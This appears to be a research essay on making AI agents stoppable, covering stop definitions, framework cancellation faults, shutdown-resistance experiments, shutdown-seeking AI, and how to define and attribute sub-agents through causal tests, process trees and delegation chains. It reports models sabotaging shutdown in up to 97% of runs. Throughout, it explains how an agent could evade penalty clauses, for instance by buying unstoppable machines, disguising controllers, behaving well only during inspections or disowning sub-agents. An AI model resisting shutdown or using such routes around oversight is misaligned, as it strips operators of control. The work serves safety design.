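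"Seven of forty" slightly understates how much the law covers, because the forty include thirteen American statutes on companion chatbots, none of which is among the seven. Counting those statutes as one item gives seven of 28. But the three laws about running systems are few on either count. None of the forty instruments fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume, so a designer can't copy a finished definition of a lasting halt from AI law.

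Perez also produced some evidence on how consistently language models can recognise a stop. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classified about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm by what had stopped the system, using written rules to choose between five mechanisms and "no stop". They agreed on about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening.

Much of that agreement could be chance, because most incidents involved no stop. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, then

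$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Perez reports a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Observed agreement ($p_o$) was 0.80, so the agreement expected by chance ($p_e$) was about 0.63. The models agreed less often on whether a stop would have been feasible, in about 60% of cases, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez warns that kappa can seem too low when one answer is so common.

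Two of the incidents show how hard it is to decide what counts as a stop. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez doesn't record this as a stop because, under his rules, a withdrawal after the harm is complete doesn't count. In 2018, Uber suspended its tests of self-driving cars after one of them killed a pedestrian. Perez records that suspension as a stop, although the harm was just as complete.

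This is only rough evidence about a penalty clause. Most of the incidents involved information, such as deepfakes and biased scores, rather than machinery. The models worked from published reports that sometimes left out what happened, so some of their disagreements may reflect missing facts rather than an unclear concept. A designer with full access to a building site could do better. Still, an agent that gains points from a favourable reading would look for the cases on which careful readers disagree.

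### What keeps running after a reported stop

Many language-model agents run inside a framework, software that passes the model's requests to tools and usually lets a user cancel a run or set a time limit on it. According to *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), such a stop should guarantee that no further effect of the run takes place once the caller sees that the run has stopped. An effect takes place when the tool can no longer take it back, for instance when the tool hands over an email for delivery.

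On the building site, this definition covers the purchasing program, which the machinery categories miss. The program violates the definition if it places any order after reporting a stop, however little computing power the order needs. The definition also leaves time for a controlled stop, since the hoist can reach its floor before the system reports that it has stopped. But steel the program ordered earlier will still arrive, and the pump would need an exemption.

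Khan tested six widely used frameworks with small programs that didn't involve a language model. In all six, some work still took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. In the five Python frameworks, this happened with tools that ran on a separate thread, which the cancel call couldn't interrupt. Three of those five cancelled tools cleanly when the tools were written in a style that allows interruption. In the JavaScript framework, even code written in that style still took effect after cancellation.

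Time limits gave more varied results. In three frameworks, a tool's effect took place after the caller had received a timeout error, though for two of them Khan had to impose the time limit from outside. Another framework, CrewAI, reported the timeout only after the late work had finished and taken effect. This satisfies Khan's definition, since nothing happened after the report, but the work didn't stop at the deadline. A definition based on what happens after the report therefore also needs a limit on how late the report may come, which $d$ sets in the test for stoppability.

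OpenAI's Agents SDK, by contrast, did not allow its time limit to be set on a kind of tool that it couldn't cancel. An agent could apply a similar check before building a machine, and refuse to start one that has no working way to stop.

These were ordinary engineering faults, and no agent was trying to evade a stop. Khan's tests show that the faults exist, but not how often they matter in practice. Each test also involved a single action already under way, which is much less serious than a production line that never stops. Khan distributes a fix, a separate program that must approve every effect before it happens and refuses any that arrive after a stop. The fix works only if every effect passes through it, and an agent that writes its own control software could leave it out.

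In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) found a similar fault in Crewroom, a desktop program Joshi built for running agents. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in each of three runs. Each time, the program immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and took full effect. The program then exited with the code that normally signals success.

By contrast, when the program's engine stopped abruptly, the command ended too in all three runs. For software, an abrupt stop may be more complete than an orderly one, though it can leave files half written. In one compromise, similar to a category 1 stop, the operating system signals a process to finish, waits a few seconds, and then ends it by force.

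Crewroom can start helpers, which are sub-agents that work for the main agent. In Joshi's tests, the helpers stopped when the main agent's user pressed Stop. Crewroom's design accounts for helpers, so it can stop them, but in the interrupted runs an ordinary command kept going. These results come only from Joshi's own product, so they are weak evidence about other software. They do suggest testing what continues to happen after a stop instead of checking a list of helpers.

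A halt may also not last. Joshi lists a fault in which a marker left by an earlier crash survives a deliberate stop. When the program restarts, the marker causes it to resume the work the user had stopped. Joshi gives no test confirming this fault.

### How wording changes compliance

Whether a language model can be stopped can depend on the wording of the order. The main evidence comes from the 2025 shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, in which an instruction to allow shutdown ended nearly all resistance from GPT-5 and o3. Perez reports that these experiments grew to more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, and that some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs.

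Most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt instead of the user's message. This is surprising because the system prompt, where developers can put standing instructions, ranks above what the user types, so the instruction should work better there.

Perez concludes that an instruction is only one more consideration for the model to weigh. That seems too pessimistic about clear wording, which worked well on GPT-5 and o3. But even o3's remaining failure rate of 2% is high for something that operates an excavator, and a small change to the prompt might raise it again. A test of whether a model can be stopped would have to use the same wording, in the same place, as the order operators will send.

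Models may also resist less often in ordinary work than in the experiments. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, where models acted wrongly in 15.8% of the cases about resisting shutdown, compared with 26.0% of those about avoiding effort.

Perez points out that a model only produces output, and that a separate program turns the output into actions. Operators can halt that program without the model's agreement by revoking its passwords, closing its accounts or cutting its connections. On the building site, closing the account with the steel supplier would end the orders. The operators would first need to know that the account exists, which depends on records of who started what. This method also wouldn't stop an excavator whose controller needs no account.

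### When shutdown is the whole goal

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get useful work from such a system by blocking its way to shutdown until it had completed certain tasks, for example by locking its shutdown button in a safe. If the system learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down instead of using the skill against people.

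Goldstein and Robinson consider this goal much easier to state than human flourishing. They suggest counting a system as shut down when its use of computing power falls below a threshold. Soares and colleagues think shutdown is hard to define, but the two groups mostly have different cases in mind. A threshold works well for the isolated computer. On the building site, however, the agent could hand the machinery to separate control programs, let its own computing fall below the threshold, and fully achieve its goal while the excavator kept digging.

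A mistaken definition matters more here than in a penalty clause, because nothing else in the agent's goal can outweigh it. Goldstein and Robinson describe several ways training could produce the wrong goal. An agent rewarded for pressing its shutdown button might come to value the press itself. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button, so that pressing it wouldn't shut the agent down. Another agent might try to shut down as many times as possible, which requires somebody to keep restarting it.

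They also distinguish temporary from permanent shutdown. An agent that expects to wake up again might set up defences beforehand so that nobody can permanently disable it while it is off. An agent that wants a permanent shutdown has less reason to do this. With an ordinary stop function, however, operators often need to restart the system after fixing it, so they want the shutdown to be temporary.

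Copies make "stopped" even harder to define. An agent that regards every copy of itself as part of itself might think that it hasn't shut down while any copy is running. Goldstein and Robinson worry that such an agent could try to destroy the whole world to make sure no copy is left running. An agent that doesn't count its copies as itself can shut down and leave them working. For an agent that may have copies, a precise definition of "stopped" therefore has to specify which other systems count as the same agent.

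Goldstein and Robinson argue that an agent can't wrongly believe that it has shut down. An agent that is thinking knows that it exists and so hasn't shut down, which leaves it little reason to keep checking whether it succeeded. This argument requires "shutdown" to mean that the agent no longer exists. If "shutdown" instead means falling below a threshold of computing power, an agent could still be thinking slowly after it had shut down, and it could misread how much computing power it was using. They also suggest a "slow shutdown" as a deterrent, in which people reduce a misbehaving agent's computing power to just above the threshold, leaving it too little to hasten its own shutdown.

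Goldstein and Robinson raise the sub-agent problem in a footnote. If people promise to shut the system down once it has made enough paperclips, it may build specialised sub-agents to help, and those might not seek shutdown. They don't think this is serious. A system that builds another AI faces much the same risks as a human developer, since the new AI might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one dangerously. The system would therefore have reason to choose a safe design, and giving the new AI a shutdown goal is a safe design that suits any task.

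This gives the system a good reason to avoid sub-agents that might get in its way, but only while it is still waiting to shut down. It has no incentive to control what a sub-agent does afterwards. If building a shutdown-seeking sub-agent would lose it 1 more point than building an ordinary one, and both would finish the paperclips on time, it will build the ordinary one.

The sub-agent could also do more than make paperclips. A system that can't open the safe might build a program that can. Once the safe was open, the system would shut down as intended, but the program could still be running, with no goal of shutting itself down.

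## What "a sub-agent created by the agent" could mean

Even if "stopped" is defined precisely, a penalty clause needs a rule for which systems it covers. Holtman's phrase "sub-agent originally created by the agent" sets two conditions. The system must be an agent, written $\mathrm{Sub}(z)$ in the clause's formula, and the main agent must have created it, written $\mathrm{Created}(z)$.

The more broadly "created" is defined, the more narrowly "agent" has to be defined. If "created" covers only machines that the AI assembled with its own tools, "agent" can safely include almost any motorized machine. If "created" also covers people the AI has recruited, "agent" has to exclude people, or the AI will be penalized for having employees.

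### Armstrong's hard cases

In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong supports his doubts about defining a sub-agent with a list of awkward cases. They include a corporation, a thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and occasionally communicate, an employee, a person the AI has seduced, and an idea that spreads through the population until everyone works for it. He also lists a pile of rocks with water running through it, which could be conceptual art or a slow computer.

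These cases are counterexamples to different simple definitions. A rule that covers only machines and programs leaves out the corporation and the spreading idea. Checking one program at a time would miss the scattered code, because no single piece has to pursue a goal. The employee pursues the agent's goal, but nobody wants the agent to lose points for being unable to switch a person off. The rocks suggest that even a complete physical description might not determine whether something is an agent.

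The employee is also a difficult case for Holtman. His model of the world contains no distinction between people and machines, so the designers have to write one into the clause.

Armstrong's best attempt is to define sub-agents as reactive intelligences with planning abilities. Some random natural events, such as a meteor heading for Earth, should have a large influence on the future. But a capable sub-agent would divert the meteor, so the event would have little influence. One could therefore search for sub-agents by looking for things that reduce the influence of such events.

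In the car factory, the accident might be a steel shortage. A production line that runs on a timer stops making engines when the steel runs out, while a line with a planning controller orders steel from another supplier and its output hardly falls.

One of Armstrong's two objections to his own definition is that somebody could program a sub-agent not to react in whatever way the definition describes. For example, the line's controller could ignore steel shortages and plan around everything else. It would lose some engines in each shortage, but the clause would no longer count it as a sub-agent.

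His other objection is that a second agent elsewhere could base its behaviour on the test. He imagines an alien agent on an asteroid that will take over the solar system if and only if it detects no sub-agent on Earth, and he thinks such cases could completely reverse the definition. A factory version would be a monopoly steel supplier that guarantees deliveries only to sites where it detects no controller. A timer line would then keep running through every shortage and look like a sub-agent, while a line with a controller would run out of steel and look like a simple machine.

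A commenter suggests banning only the creation of other superintelligences, because lesser sub-agents are much less dangerous without their controller. That rule would be easier to apply in extreme cases, but it would exempt the engine line.

### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) has since proposed a formal definition of "agent". It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some systems by their mechanics and others by their beliefs and desires. A system is an agent if a goal describes it better than a rule from inputs to outputs does, and otherwise it is a device. A falling stone is a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

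The test compares how well the two kinds of description predict what the system did. Let $M_g$ be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many possible goals, and $M_d$ its probability averaged over many possible rules. If both kinds of description start with equal odds, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the test favoured "agent" by about 900 to 1. It also favoured "agent" when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. It classified running in circles, following the walls and moving at random as the behaviour of a device, with a probability of 92% for random movement.

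To see how this would work on the engine line, suppose that in each step the line can make petrol engines, gearboxes or pumps, or stand idle. An inspector watches it make petrol engines for 20 steps in a row. In a simplified version of the formulas, the inspector considers four goals, one for each option, and allows any rate of mistakes. Only the goal of making engines fits, so

$$M_g \approx \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{21} = \frac{1}{84}$$

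The inspector also considers every rule that picks among the four options with fixed probabilities. Averaged over all of these rules, the same record has the probability

$$M_d = \frac{3! \times 20!}{23!} = \frac{1}{1771}$$

The line therefore has about a 95% probability of being an agent. But the record would be the same whether a planning controller or a timer ran the line, so a line run by a timer also gets about 95%. The designers may welcome this, since they want the clause to count the timer line. They would be less happy that the cooling pump also looks like an agent, because it too does the same useful thing in every step.

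The result depends heavily on the inspector. With a hundred candidate goals instead of four, and only one that fits, $M_g$ falls to 1/2,100 and the probability of "agent" to 46%. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative because it depends on what the observer already knows. For a penalty clause, however, somebody has to fix the list of goals in advance, and the agent will then gain from building lines whose goals aren't on it.

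The line can also be disguised by leaving its controller idle in 3 of the 20 steps. This lowers the probability of "agent" under the original four goals to 44% and reduces the line's output by only 15%. Armstrong's first objection therefore applies fully here.

### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may block a pipe perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

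Their main example is a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 90% and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. By going right it finds the cheese with a probability of

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and by going left, 0.30. If experimenters move the cheese to the left in 90% of trials and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. It also changes direction if the ice makes it slip the wrong way most of the time. The mouse is an agent because its choices follow from what they lead to.

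The inspector could similarly rewire the engine line so that the "engine" setting produces gearboxes and the "gearbox" setting produces engines. A controller that learns of the change will switch settings and go on making engines, while the timer will keep the old setting and produce gearboxes. This test therefore distinguishes two lines that looked identical under Orseau's test.

A further experiment shows whether the controller's final goal is engines or cars. The inspector sends all the engines to a warehouse, so that they no longer end up in cars, and then rewires the line again. If the controller still adapts, engines are its final goal; if not, they were only a means to cars. This test would be useful for the clause, since it should identify sub-agents that work on a sub-goal, which $R_S$ tends to overlook.

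| | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector needs | A record of inputs and outputs, a list of possible goals and a model of the factory | The power to change what the line's actions lead to, and to let the line learn of it |
| Line with a planning controller | Agent (95%) | Agent |
| Line on a timer | Agent (95%) | Not an agent |
| Line with a trained controller that no longer learns | Agent (95%) | Not an agent |

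The last row is a problem for the clause. Kenton and colleagues point out that most systems trained by reinforcement learning would follow a different policy only if somebody retrained them, so the finished policy generally isn't an agent by their definition. But an engine line with such a controller could cause as much trouble as one that keeps learning. Language-model agents are harder to classify, because their weights don't change in use either, but they can choose differently when somebody tells them about the rewiring.

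Kenton and colleagues solve this by including the process that created the system. A thermostat won't adapt if somebody turns the heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. The same reasoning applies to the timer line, since the main agent would have set the timer differently if the wiring had been different. But it also applies to every spanner and fence the main agent makes for a purpose. $\mathrm{Sub}(z)$ would then exclude hardly anything, and the definition would have to rely on $\mathrm{Created}(z)$ to limit what counts.

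Copies cause a different problem because the procedure for finding agents groups together all decisions that serve the same goal. In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot share a goal, and the procedure wrongly identifies them as a single agent. If the factory's agent built a copy of itself, the procedure would presumably treat the two as one agent with two bodies and find no sub-agent.

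The number of agents also depends on which variables the inspector puts in the model. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common kind of learning system in which one component picks actions and another rates them. The system counts as two agents in a detailed model and as one in a coarser but equally accurate model. With a $K$ of 50, an unstoppable line that worked this way would reduce the main agent's score by 100 points a step under the detailed model and by 50 under the coarser one.

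*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that this definition can give opposite answers for two versions of essentially the same model, depending on whether the modeller includes extra variables for how each part of the system works. It proposes a continuous measure instead of a yes-or-no test. A clause could multiply $K$ by such a measure, so that the penalty would be a few points for a thermostat-like controller and many for a capable planner. The agent would then have no sharp cut-off to keep its sub-agents just below, but it would still gain from making them score low on the measure.

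Testing by intervention is harder to fool than observation, but the proof that it works assumes that every agent always makes its best response to the changes. A controller that recognised the rewiring as a test could leave the setting alone, produce gearboxes until the inspection ended, and then switch back.

Neither definition helps much with Armstrong's corporation and employee. Kenton and colleagues use a firm that sets prices as an example of an agent, and say their method reliably counts humans as agents too. That is surely correct, but a clause built on their definition therefore needs an exception for people. Without one, only the words "originally created by the agent" would keep the agent from being penalized for each person it works with.

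### Three readings of "originally created by"

"Created" could mean that the system would not exist had the agent done nothing. In the notation used for causal indifference,

$$\mathrm{Created}_1(z) \iff z \text{ exists, and under } \mathrm{do}(\text{agent does nothing}) \text{ it would not}$$

This needs a forecast of how the world would have gone without the agent, which is what impact measures need as well.

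"Created by the agent" could instead mean that the agent was an actual cause of the system. The difference matters when there is a backup cause. Suppose Anna and Ben throw stones at a bottle. Anna's stone breaks it, and Ben's flies through the empty space a moment later. Anna broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her throw. Under definitions of actual cause, we hold some facts fixed, in this case that Ben's stone hit nothing, and then check whether the bottle would still have broken without Anna's throw.

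Or it could mean that a provenance record, a log that people or machines keep as things are made, leads back to the agent:

$$\mathrm{Created}_3(z) \iff \mathrm{Maker}(z) \text{ is the agent, or } \mathrm{Created}_3(\mathrm{Maker}(z))$$

The second half of this definition covers sub-agents of sub-agents. An inspector can check it without any theory of causes, but only if the log is complete.

Six cases show where the readings differ. The agent copies itself onto a rented server. It buys an unstoppable engine line that a manufacturer has in stock. It removes the stop receiver from a line that was in the factory before the agent arrived. It hires a contractor, who builds an unstoppable line by hand. One of its sub-agents launches a sub-agent of its own. Finally, it builds a line that a rival firm would otherwise have built the following week.

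| Case | Would not exist had the agent done nothing | Agent was an actual cause | Record names the agent as maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | Yes | Yes | Only if something logged the copying |
| Line bought from stock | No | No | No; it names the manufacturer |
| Old line without its receiver | No | No | No; it names the original maker |
| Line built by a hired human | Yes | Yes | No; it names the contractor |
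| Sub-agent's own sub-agent | Yes | Yes, on most accounts | Only through the sub-agent's entry |
| Line a rival would have built anyway | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the three readings covers the line the agent bought or the one it altered. These are probably the easiest ways around the clause, since buying a machine or cutting a wire takes less effort than building anything. A clause based on ownership would cover both lines, because the agent's operator owns them. The word "created" doesn't cover them, because each line existed before the agent bought or altered it. The clause should instead cover the agent's act of putting an unstoppable line to work in the factory.

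Designers could therefore ask whether an unstoppable line would be running here if the agent had done nothing, rather than whether this particular line would be. For both lines, the answer is yes. Designers also wouldn't have to decide how many parts the agent must replace before an old line becomes a new one. Repainting a line doesn't affect whether it can be stopped, but changing a single instruction in its controller can make it unresponsive to stop signals.

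An agent could exploit the reading based on doing nothing in cases like the rival's line. If a rival would have built the same line with a probability of 90%, the agent can expect to be responsible for only a tenth of it, and a penalty of 50 points shrinks to 5. The agent then gains by looking for unstoppable machines that others are planning and building them first. It might also create the rival, by placing a standing order with another firm that takes effect unless the agent builds the line. This trick works if each step is compared with doing nothing in that step, because once the order is in place the line will appear either way. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted prevents it, since the standing order wouldn't exist there.

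Relying on the record alone could miss a machine that the agent hired a contractor to build. An actual-cause reading counts that machine as created by the agent, unless the designers also adopt a rule that courts sometimes apply, in which a person's free and informed choice breaks the causal chain between an earlier act and a later harm. Under that rule, the agent could avoid the penalty on any machine by paying a person to build it.

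The causal readings also cover far too much. Suppose two people meet because the factory hired them both, and they later have a child. The child wouldn't exist if the agent had done nothing, adapts to the consequences of its own actions, and has no stop function. On a literal reading, the agent loses $K$ points in every step of the child's life.

An exception for humans would exclude the child, but the same problem can arise with machines. A firm that sells to the factory might use its profits to build a robot that has nothing to do with cars. It seems to matter whether the agent acted in order to bring the new system about. Kenton and colleagues suggest a test for this, because they count an influence as goal-directed only if the system exerting it would have acted differently had the influence been different. The agent hired the contractor to get an engine line, and wouldn't have done so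 if the contractor built nothing. It would have hired the couple whether or not they went on to have a child.

This looks like the most promising repair to "created", but it has two problems. It exempts the agent from the penalty for careless accidents, such as a program that escapes from a test and spreads. It also requires finding out what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose, which means running it in simulation and trusting that it behaves there as it does in the factory.

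### Process trees and containers

For decades, operating systems have recorded which program started which. On Linux and similar systems, every running program is a numbered process, and the system stores the number of the parent process that started it. These links form a tree that leads back to the first process, which starts when the computer boots. Joshi defines helper agents by the same parent-child relation.

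However, the tree records only parents that are still running. If a parent ends before its child, the system assigns the orphan to another process, usually the one at the root of the tree. The child keeps running, but its entry no longer shows which process started it. Programmers use this on purpose to keep a background service going after the program that launched it has closed. This behaviour is a problem for a shutdown clause, because switching off the main agent erases its link to whatever it started. A clause would need a permanent log that records each process's parent number when the process starts.

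The agent's own account can be incomplete too. In one failure Joshi lists, a program starts a command while the model's reply is still arriving, then discards the reply because of an error. The command can keep running under an identifier the model never received.

Containers solve the orphan problem by tracking processes by group instead of by parent. A container is a group of processes that the operating system keeps apart from the rest of the computer. Child processes start in their parent's group and normally stay there after the parent ends, so operators can end the whole group without knowing which process started which. On Linux, when the first process in an ordinary container ends, the system ends all the others too. If the agent and everything it launches run in one container, this comes close to meeting the fourth condition of 2015.

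The weakness is that a process can have another program or a person start things for it. If it has permission to use the service that manages containers, it can request a new container. The service then becomes the parent, and the new container lies outside the old group. An agent could also email a program to a person who runs it on another computer, which the first computer's process tree doesn't cover.

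### Identifiers for AI agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that anyone dealing with it can use to look up relevant information. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares these identifiers to process numbers, which let an operating system monitor or restrict one program without affecting the others. It notes that the identifiers could be stolen, and that extending the scheme to all software may be infeasible because ordinary programs have no identifiers. The engine line's controller is probably an ordinary program.

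Copies are particularly hard to identify. One natural identifier is a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if the weights do. But *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release have the same hash, so it can't distinguish them. According to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to particular hardware. Existing systems can tell copies apart by issuing short-lived credentials to each running process, but these credentials show only that a trusted process is running, not what it will do next.

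Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry figure that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If ten agents share a key and one of them orders an unstoppable line, the supplier can't tell from its log which one did.

An agent's identifier doesn't show who made it, so developers have proposed delegation chains, which list each step from the original user to the current agent. In *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common log-in standard, each step records who passed on authority, who received it, when, and what it permits. Whoever checks the chain must confirm that the receiver in one step is the giver in the next, and that no step grants more authority than the giver had. The chain expresses the recursive half of $\mathrm{Created}_3$ in a form that software can check.

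The delegation chain records who authorized a system, which isn't always who created it. An agent can delegate a task to a system that already existed, so a penalty clause based on the chain would usefully cover a bought or hired agent that accepts a task through it. But an agent can also build a system without giving it any authority, and the clause would miss that system. An example is a production line on a timer, which can run without anyone's permission once it has steel and power.

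*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats reconstructing the chain and recording provenance as the same operation. It describes schemes in which every system in the chain signs its own contribution, but notes that designers can't always enforce this when the systems come from different makers. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking chains of more than one step. In late 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale, and nothing in the 2026 surveys suggests that this has changed much.

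A signed delegation chain can still name the wrong parent agent. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) considers an attacker who steals the signing key of the service that runs a child agent. If only the child's side signs the link to its parent, the attacker can name any agent as the parent, but the false claim fails if the parent's side must sign too. In a test on a local network, all 30 genuine tasks passed the check and the forged claim failed. The signatures lengthened the average task from 771 to 813 milliseconds.

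Requiring two signatures protects a parent from false accusations, which matters if each accusation lowers its score by $K$. But under a penalty clause the more likely fraud is a parent disowning a real child, and a missing signature makes that easier. To prevent this, services would have to refuse to run any agent whose chain is incomplete. Liu and Yu state that all their designs fail if an attacker controls the keys on both sides. In their design the keys are held by hosting services rather than agents, so a factory agent couldn't sign for itself. An agent that set up its own hosting service could, and preventing that would depend on whoever decides which services may join the register.

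### Attribution in financial markets

EU trading rules are stricter. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. For that purpose, a firm must be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent to a trading venue.

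This rule is more practical than a general duty to record origins because it applies to actions, whether the firm wrote, bought or copied the algorithm. An order has to pass through a venue to have any effect, so there is one place to check it, and there is always a person or a desk to call. A similar rule for the factory would require every purchase of steel to name the program that placed it and somebody who answers for that program. The engine line could then be traced through its purchases, even if nobody recorded who built it.

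This approach works only where transactions have to pass through a checkpoint. An algorithm that buys steel by email doesn't use a trading venue, and a production line with a year's supply already in its warehouse doesn't place orders.

Process trees, delegation chains and order records cover only what happens inside the system that keeps them. Designers could presume that the agent is responsible for every unrecorded machine on its site, which would give it a reason to keep good records. Extending this presumption beyond the site, however, would give the agent a reason to disable strangers' machines.

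Even a complete record of which agent created which would miss groups that nobody set up, such as agents that different firms launched separately but that later began working together.
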